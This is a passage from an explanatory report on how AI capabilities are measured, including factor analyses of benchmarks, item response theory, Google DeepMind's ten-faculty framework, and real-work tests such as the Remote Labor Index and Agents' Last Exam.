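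They also suggest that the factor might be stronger than in people partly because some of the tests had thousands of items, which makes scores very consistent, and none covered spatial ability. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human range. The number of parameters in a model correlated with its general factor score at 0.54, so the factor may partly reflect the models' size and amount of training rather than a single ability that they used for every task.

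### Whether the general factor is breaking up

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes a general factor that summarizes correlations from one that causes them. Tests could correlate because newer models are better at everything. He tested this explanation using five benchmarks and the 19 models that had scores on all of them. The largest dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. After he removed the part of each score that the model's release date predicted, it still accounted for 77%. So general progress over time explains some of the factor but not most of it.

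Krakauer also divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis in each one, using four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of variation in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models became more specialized once some of them began to reason before answering, but he accepts that four models are too few to confirm this. Completely unrelated scores from four models on four tests would give a share of about 60% on average, because so few points always lie close to some line. The 64% is therefore almost no evidence either way. By 2025, the best models were also scoring near the maximum on several of these benchmarks, and a ceiling effect weakens correlations just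 as a floor effect does.

When he subtracted the general factor from the scores on the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. This is weak evidence that models specialize, because it follows mostly from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so what remains of a model's five scores has to add up to about zero. A model that is above expectations on one benchmark must be below them on others, which forces the average correlation to around −0.25. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, which suggests that they share something beyond the general factor.

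The strength of the factor also depends on the tests. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variation. In CogBattery's 13 psychological tasks, the largest dimension explained only 39%. Hou and colleagues also found that grouping tasks by human abilities, such as working memory, predicted scores no more reliably than grouping them at random. The two studies tested very different sets of models, so the choice of tests may not explain the whole gap.

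Models can have uneven profiles even when their scores show a strong general factor. Factor analysis is based on whether the models that score higher than others on one test also tend to do so on other tests, so it doesn't show whether each model does equally well on all of them. If three models scored 60%, 75% and 90% in mathematics and 2%, 5% and 8% on counting blocks, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, yet every model would be far better at mathematics.

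### Item response theory and an even profile

Models did show fairly even profiles on a newer benchmark from Meta, *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026). Its 820 problems require several kinds of thinking at once but little specialist knowledge. In one, the model is given a letter dated October 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead and is asked which building hosted the meeting described in the letter. ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened, and the model has to notice this instead of answering the question.

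They scored the models with item response theory, a method that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each item together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance rises to 73% on an item with a discrimination of 1, and to 88% on an item with a discrimination of 2. Solving a hard item is therefore stronger evidence of ability than solving an easy one, and a test taker who missed some items can still get a fair estimate.

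Patel and colleagues adapted the formula to allow partial credit and to correct for differences between the five AI judges, whose average marks varied by up to 8 percentage points. The method also does not count technical failures as wrong answers. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting failed to return a complete answer 2.3% of the time, which pushed its simple average below that of the next-highest setting, although its estimated ability was higher.

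The benchmark covered 22 models, many of them at several settings. Their overall abilities spanned about three units, but a model's ability in any one of the seven categories was usually within a few tenths of a unit of its overall ability. At a discrimination of 1, a difference of 0.3 units raises a 50% chance of success to 57%. Some models did markedly better in one category, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on lateral thinking, but none had results as uneven as GPT-5's in the ten-ability battery, where it got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory.

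Patel and colleagues attribute the even scores to the fact that each of their problems draws on several abilities. Suppose a model reasons correctly 95% of the time and reads images correctly 50% of the time. Separate tests would show a 45-point gap. If every problem requires both abilities, and errors are independent, the model scores about 48% in every category. The total is accurate, but the category scores don't show that the model's weakness is reading images.

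The scoring method, item response theory, estimates difficulty from the same models whose abilities it measures. If every model is bad at spatial problems, it rates those problems as difficult and doesn't lower any model's spatial score. A category score can therefore show that one model is weaker than the others, but not that all of them are weak. Patel and colleagues did find that spatial and logical problems were among the hardest, while following instructions was easy. We can't tell whether people working without AI would find the same, because the human participants in this study could use AI models.

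### How much the choice of tests creates the jaggedness

The uneven profiles come from test batteries that try to isolate abilities and compare models with people. Both choices make gaps easier to see. A battery can also reveal more gaps by covering things that GIM leaves out, such as sound, video and memory between sessions.

Percentiles can also exaggerate the unevenness. If a model scores 10 points below the human average on two tests, it would be at about the 31st percentile on a test where human scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but at about the 2nd on one where the standard deviation is 5. The model would look much weaker on the second test only because people's scores vary less there.

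But some of the unevenness is real. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better on algebra problems in words than on matching problems in pictures, and that comparison didn't depend on differences between people. The choice of domains determines how much of a model's unevenness a test reveals, and the human comparison determines which gaps count as large, but neither could have produced the gap between words and pictures.

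### Rating questions by what they demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reject methods whose results change whenever new models are added. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier factor analyses that support their objection, because they found different factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor and a mixture of knowledge and reading. Different tests may explain part of the disagreement, but a factor that disappears when the set of models changes is not a good basis for naming an ability.

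Zhou and colleagues instead rate the questions. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other people's beliefs. A question gets 0 on a scale if it doesn't make that demand, and 5 or more if the demand is very high. A hard puzzle about which groups overlap might get 4 for logic and 0 for understanding beliefs. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people, averaging 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

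To estimate a model's ability to meet one kind of demand, the researchers take the questions where that demand is at least as high as all the others and plot the model's success rate at each level. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding hundreds of hard questions would lower its average score but hardly change this estimate. Adding other models to the study would hardly change it either.

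The ratings also show that a benchmark of questions from a Chinese civil service exam, which is supposed to test logical reasoning, makes considerable demands on several other abilities. A low score on it is therefore weak evidence of poor logical reasoning.

The researchers then trained a simple program for each of 15 models to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. Given one question that the model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A fine-tuned language model that read the full questions did equally well. On types of task that were new to both, the program scored 81% and the language model 79%. On entirely new benchmarks, the program fell to 75%, and the language model fell much further. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*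 (2026) has since used the same kind of ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers.

This is better evidence than a correlation between benchmarks, because the ratings had to predict results that the program had not seen. But it doesn't fully establish that the 18 abilities exist in models. Questions that demand more of one ability often demand more of others, and Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set, so the ratings may mostly capture how hard a question is in general. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. The questions were also text only, so the study can't explain the visual weaknesses that account for so many low scores.

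### The case against human tests, and a reply

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

Sühr and colleagues' first argument is that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population and that its scores have no established meaning outside it. The SAT, for example, was made for older adolescents and can't be used to assess young children. Someone who passes the bar exam has usually learned much that the exam doesn't test, including that lawyers must not invent precedents. We can't assume the same of a language model that passes. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that AI had made up.

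They also argue that many comparisons were almost certain to support the claims drawn from them. On a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, the human average is often close to 3. Many traits are measured with items worded in opposite directions, so a model that gives every item the same answer also scores near 3. Its profile then looks human, even though its answers may not depend on the questions. A correlation between a new "intelligence" benchmark and older ones is similarly weak evidence, because they might all measure how much computing power went into training.

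The same score could also mean different things in two models. MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer could raise a model's average substantially by training it on legal material, without making it more generally intelligent.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the best reply in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They say their approach concerns what a system can accomplish, not how, so a test doesn't have to find the same mechanism in a person and a machine. For memory, they deliberately ignore the human division into short-term and long-term stores and ask only how well the system keeps track of information. On this view, if most adults can remember a colleague's instructions and a system can't, that is a limitation whatever the cause.

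The reply works for claims about the tasks themselves. If a model can't count the blocks in a test, that failure is real whether or not measurement invariance holds. The difficulty returns when people use the score to predict performance on other tasks, which is usually why they give the test. Decades of research connect people's reasoning scores to their results at school and work. Burnell and colleagues expect each ability in their list to matter in practice, but they accept that researchers still have to show this for AI systems.

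Sühr and colleagues want tests designed for AI, but calibrating one requires a representative sample of models. Nobody has defined what that would be, and they list this as an open problem. Thousands of public models are variations on a few originals, and new ones keep changing the population. Sühr and colleagues also agree that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, provided nobody treats the ranking as a measurement of a human trait.

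### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

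The evaluation has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and pass an independent audit.
2. A large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate the system's percentile among these people, and publish the ten results as a profile.

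Publishing a profile avoids the arbitrary weights behind a single AGI score, but testers still have to combine several tasks into one result for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest item response theory as one way to do this. They also want every result to include an estimate of its uncertainty, because the choice of prompts, poorly targeted tasks and random variation between runs can all change the result.

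They treat a score below the human median in any of the ten faculties as a significant weakness, and scores above the median in all ten as a sign that a system would do well in many real situations. If people's scores followed a normal distribution and the faculties correlated at 0.5, about the average for cognitive tests, only one person in 11 would meet the second standard.

The framework addresses several problems with earlier batteries, especially small human samples and public questions, but researchers still need to check measurement invariance. The list of faculties comes from research on people, and Burnell and colleagues say that some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant to AI and that AI may have abilities people lack. Comparing which items are hardest for people and for models would be a useful check. If the order tended to reverse within a faculty, as it did across the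 categories of Humanity's First Exam, a single scale would fit the two groups badly, and a percentile on it would be hard to interpret.

Suitable tests are also missing for several faculties. In March 2026, Google launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, to fill the five largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had until April 16 to design tests and try them on frontier models, and Burnell and colleagues promised results on June 1. The contest was for tests, not complete profiles, and the three profiles in the March paper describe hypothetical systems.

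## Tests made of real work

A profile of ten abilities doesn't show whether a system can draw a floor plan that a client would pay for. Researchers can test that directly by giving AI agents whole jobs that people have already completed. Two large tests do this. People judge the finished work in one, and software does most of the checking in the other.

### Freelance projects and a reasonable client

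*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional produced. The projects include architecture, product design, game development, animation and audio editing. On average, they took the professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633.

The researchers started from Upwork's 64 categories of work. They ruled out physical jobs, jobs whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and jobs that judges could not easily assess in a web browser (such as back-end programming). They also dropped projects that required client contact or teamwork. The overall score depends on the mix of work in the 23 categories that remain, which include much more design, audio and video than earlier tests of agents. Those tests concentrated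 on software, research and writing, where models were already fairly good.

Three judges compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but these often failed to show whether a project was complete. For example, a design could satisfy the checklist and still look unprofessional.

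The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers rechecked every AI result that the judges had accepted, which guards against scores that are too high but not too low. They expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and the decisions become harder.

The human standard is also higher than any one person could meet. Each project came from a specialist, and few people can animate in 3D, design a house and mix a soundtrack. An AI that completes 40% of the projects may therefore cover more of this work than any single freelancer could.

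### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. GPT-5 completed 1.7%, although it had scored 57 out of 100 on the ten-ability battery. Strengths can offset weaknesses in the battery's total but not in these projects, because a client who ordered an animation will reject a bad one however good the accompanying text is.

Scores this low also make it hard to tell models apart, so judges compared the AI results with each other as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 0.8% of the projects, and the ratings from these comparisons imply that Manus would beat it about 64% of the time. Newer models generally rated higher than older ones, so models were improving at this work in 2025, even though clients would have rejected almost all of their results.

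Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for the new model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 ran at high effort, which is not its highest setting, so extra reasoning time is unlikely to explain its lead.

### The Berkeley study and its two scores

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested AI models in more than 50 industries with a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 24.0% for GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex. *AI模型職場任務實測失靈 頂尖技術通過率僅24%* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives 24% as the top score, and The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July 2026 that models had scored below 25%. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) links to the same paper but gives 26.2%,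 apparently from a different version of the results.

OpenAI later reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on this test, but that is an average score that includes partial credit, whereas the 24.0% is a full-pass rate, the share of tasks on which an agent got everything right. In a machining task, for example, the scoring program gives zero if the cutting tool collides with anything. Otherwise, it measures how closely the finished surface matches the reference, and an imperfect part earns some credit without counting as a pass.

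*Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research center Berkeley RDI, gives both figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard gives them for two newer models.

| Model | Full-pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, best result on each measure | 24.0% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% |

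On the same measure, the pass rate had risen by ten points by September, but comparing the July headline with OpenAI's figure would suggest that scores had more than doubled. The headline was also out of date when The College Fix published it, because the Berkeley newsletter had reported Sol's 30.6% four days earlier.

Both measures are useful. The table implies that Astra earned about 38% of the credit on tasks it did not pass ((59.3 − 34.2) / 65.8). Those tasks are failures for an employer who wants finished work without supervision, but someone who plans to correct a draft may still save time. Partial credit doesn't show how long the corrections would take.

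The evidence about individual industries is much thinner than the headline suggests. Sun and colleagues collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, but the main results cover only the 152 public ones, an average of fewer than three per field. Even the overall pass rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The public set includes every task in the hardest tier, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed a larger share of the full collection. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* page describes a newer version with 122 tasks, whose scores may not be comparable with these.

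GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had similar strengths. Their average scores were roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and under 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suspect that training included far more code-related work than specialized professional work. The education tasks may also have been harder, but the results include no human scores to check this against.

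### Why the work failed

Both groups of researchers recorded what went wrong. Mazeika and colleagues grouped judges' comments from about 400 evaluations, and one piece of work could have several problems. Sun and colleagues had AI models read the records of Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs and assign each a cause, excluding those that ran out of time or computing resources. Neither group used the five explanations of a low score, so the last column is an interpretation.

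| Recorded problem | Share | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Remote Labor Index** | | |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Missing ability, sometimes strict judging |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Ability not used, or limits of the tools |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Setup, or failure to check the work |
| Inconsistent files | 14.8% | Missing ability |
| **Agents' Last Exam** | | |
| Wrong strategy | 30% | Missing ability, or ability not used |
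| Lack of specialist knowledge | 25% | Missing ability |
| Stopped early or left something out | 17% | Ability not used |
| Wrong format or location | 10% | Ability not used |
| Programming or calculation error | 8% | Ability not used |
| Invented data or results | 6% | Missing ability |
| Trouble with the screen interface | 4% | Setup, or missing ability |

Some of the freelance work would have failed by any standard. Agents delivered 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes, made childlike drawings, and showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of these failures to the weaknesses shown by the ten-ability battery. An agent that can't see or hear its own work properly can't find the mistakes in it. In both tests, weak vision and hearing make models fail whole jobs as well as lose points on puzzles. The successes only partly fit this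 pattern. Agents did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts, but also at separating vocals from music and designing logos.

Chart reading is a poor guide to success on these projects, however. Fable 5.2 completed twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, though their scores on the Chartography test were close, at 73.4% and 71.0%. Something other than chart reading, which is only one kind of vision, must account for at least part of the difference.

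Some failures also come from the setup a model works in. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the freelance projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a desktop, a difference of only about two projects. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Anthropic's harness and 20.4% in Cursor's.

Neither list has a category for a faulty task or a wrong reference answer. If a scoring program rejected a good result, anyone analyzing the failure would look for a mistake in the agent's work and probably find one. Experts reviewed the reference results before Sun and colleagues accepted a task, which should make such cases rarer but can't rule them out. The last of the five explanations, that a test measures something different in a machine than in a person, matters less here, because a client needs the same animation whether a person or a machine makes it.

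Neither test depends much on long-term memory, the largest gap in the ten-ability battery, because every project is self-contained and the agent has no earlier work to remember. GPT-5.5 passed 23.0% of tasks in a simplified harness that Sun and colleagues built without long-term memory, compared with 21.1% in the fuller system that harness was based on. Memory may still matter at work, but these tests can't measure what an employee gains from knowing a company for a year.

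### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A program can check whether code runs or a column of figures adds up, but it has much more trouble judging whether a research plan is promising. This matters because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. When a program can check the results, it can give these rewards automatically and in huge numbers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

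The evaluation organization METR looked at both kinds of task in November 2026. It expresses difficulty as a time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

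Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

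Scores on real work are stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. *ShellBench* (2026) explains that AutomationBench consists of business workflows in simulated apps, some with misleading records planted in them, and that a program checks the final state. Anthropic lists AutomationBench scores beside those from the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work.

| Model | AutomationBench, checked by program | Remote Labor Index, judged by people |
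|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 51.4% | 41.3% |

All four models scored higher on AutomationBench, the checkable test, than on the freelance projects. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by 20 points on AutomationBench and 23 on the freelance projects, so the gap narrowed by 3 points. But the two tests involve different work, and one pair of models is too few to establish a trend.

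A task can be hard even when software can check the result. Software grades 93% of the task types in Agents' Last Exam. Its designers turned down proposals such as "design a role-playing game with monsters" and preferred tasks that ask for an exact copy of an existing game, which software can compare with the original. Even so, the best pass rate on the hardest tier was 2.6%, or one task out of 38. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which tests long tasks from banking, consulting and law, reported a top score of 24.0% in January.

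Human judges don't always give AI models low scores. In GDPval, a 2025 test, experts compared AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations without knowing which was which. Mazeika and colleagues say the models are close to matching humans on some of this work, such as writing, web searches and administrative tasks. That same year, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. The length and type of the work must therefore explain much of the difference, though the judging may have contributed, since judges of the freelance projects knew which result was the professional's.

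How the work is judged can still change which model ranks higher. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% on a checklist and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 led slightly in head-to-head ratings, 1800 to 1785. Gemini 4 Carbon had almost the same checklist score as Opus 5.5 but a rating of only 1611, which on the usual scale means it would lose to Opus 5.5 in about three comparisons out of four. The comparisons evidently reflected qualities that the checklist missed, which might be sound judgement or just an attractive layout.

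Missing context is the hardest explanation to test. A freelancer could have asked the client what "modern" meant, but the agent has only the brief, which the freelancer supplied after finishing the job. METR's staff know which tests METR needs, and a capable newcomer without that knowledge might also propose nothing useful in the first week. Researchers could measure the effect of missing context by giving a model and outside experts the same background documents and letting both ask questions. Until someone does, METR's result is good evidence that models can't yet replace its staff at this task, but weaker evidence that they lack judgement in general.

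### Fast improvement and fixed limits

The automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which should not have happened if something in the design of these models prevented them from doing professional work. The fixed limits that remain must be narrower. Memorized answers are unlikely to have caused the rise, because Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private.

But the rise in the score exaggerates the rise in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of equal size, so a small step in ability can produce a large step on a benchmark. All-or-nothing scoring makes this worse. Suppose a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 83% of the time finishes about 2.5% of projects, and one that does so 96% of the time finishes about 44%. By the same arithmetic, the 2025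 score made agents look weaker at the individual steps than they were.

It also means that a few kinds of step that models can't do at all would hold the score down, however reliable the rest became. The hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam may contain such steps. In results from mid-2026, agents earned at most 12.8% there even with partial credit, so they weren't just failing over small details. Claude Opus 5.5 has since passed 58 of the 152 public tasks, but all 58 could be among the 114 outside the hardest tier, so its higher total doesn't show whether models have started to solve the hardest ones.
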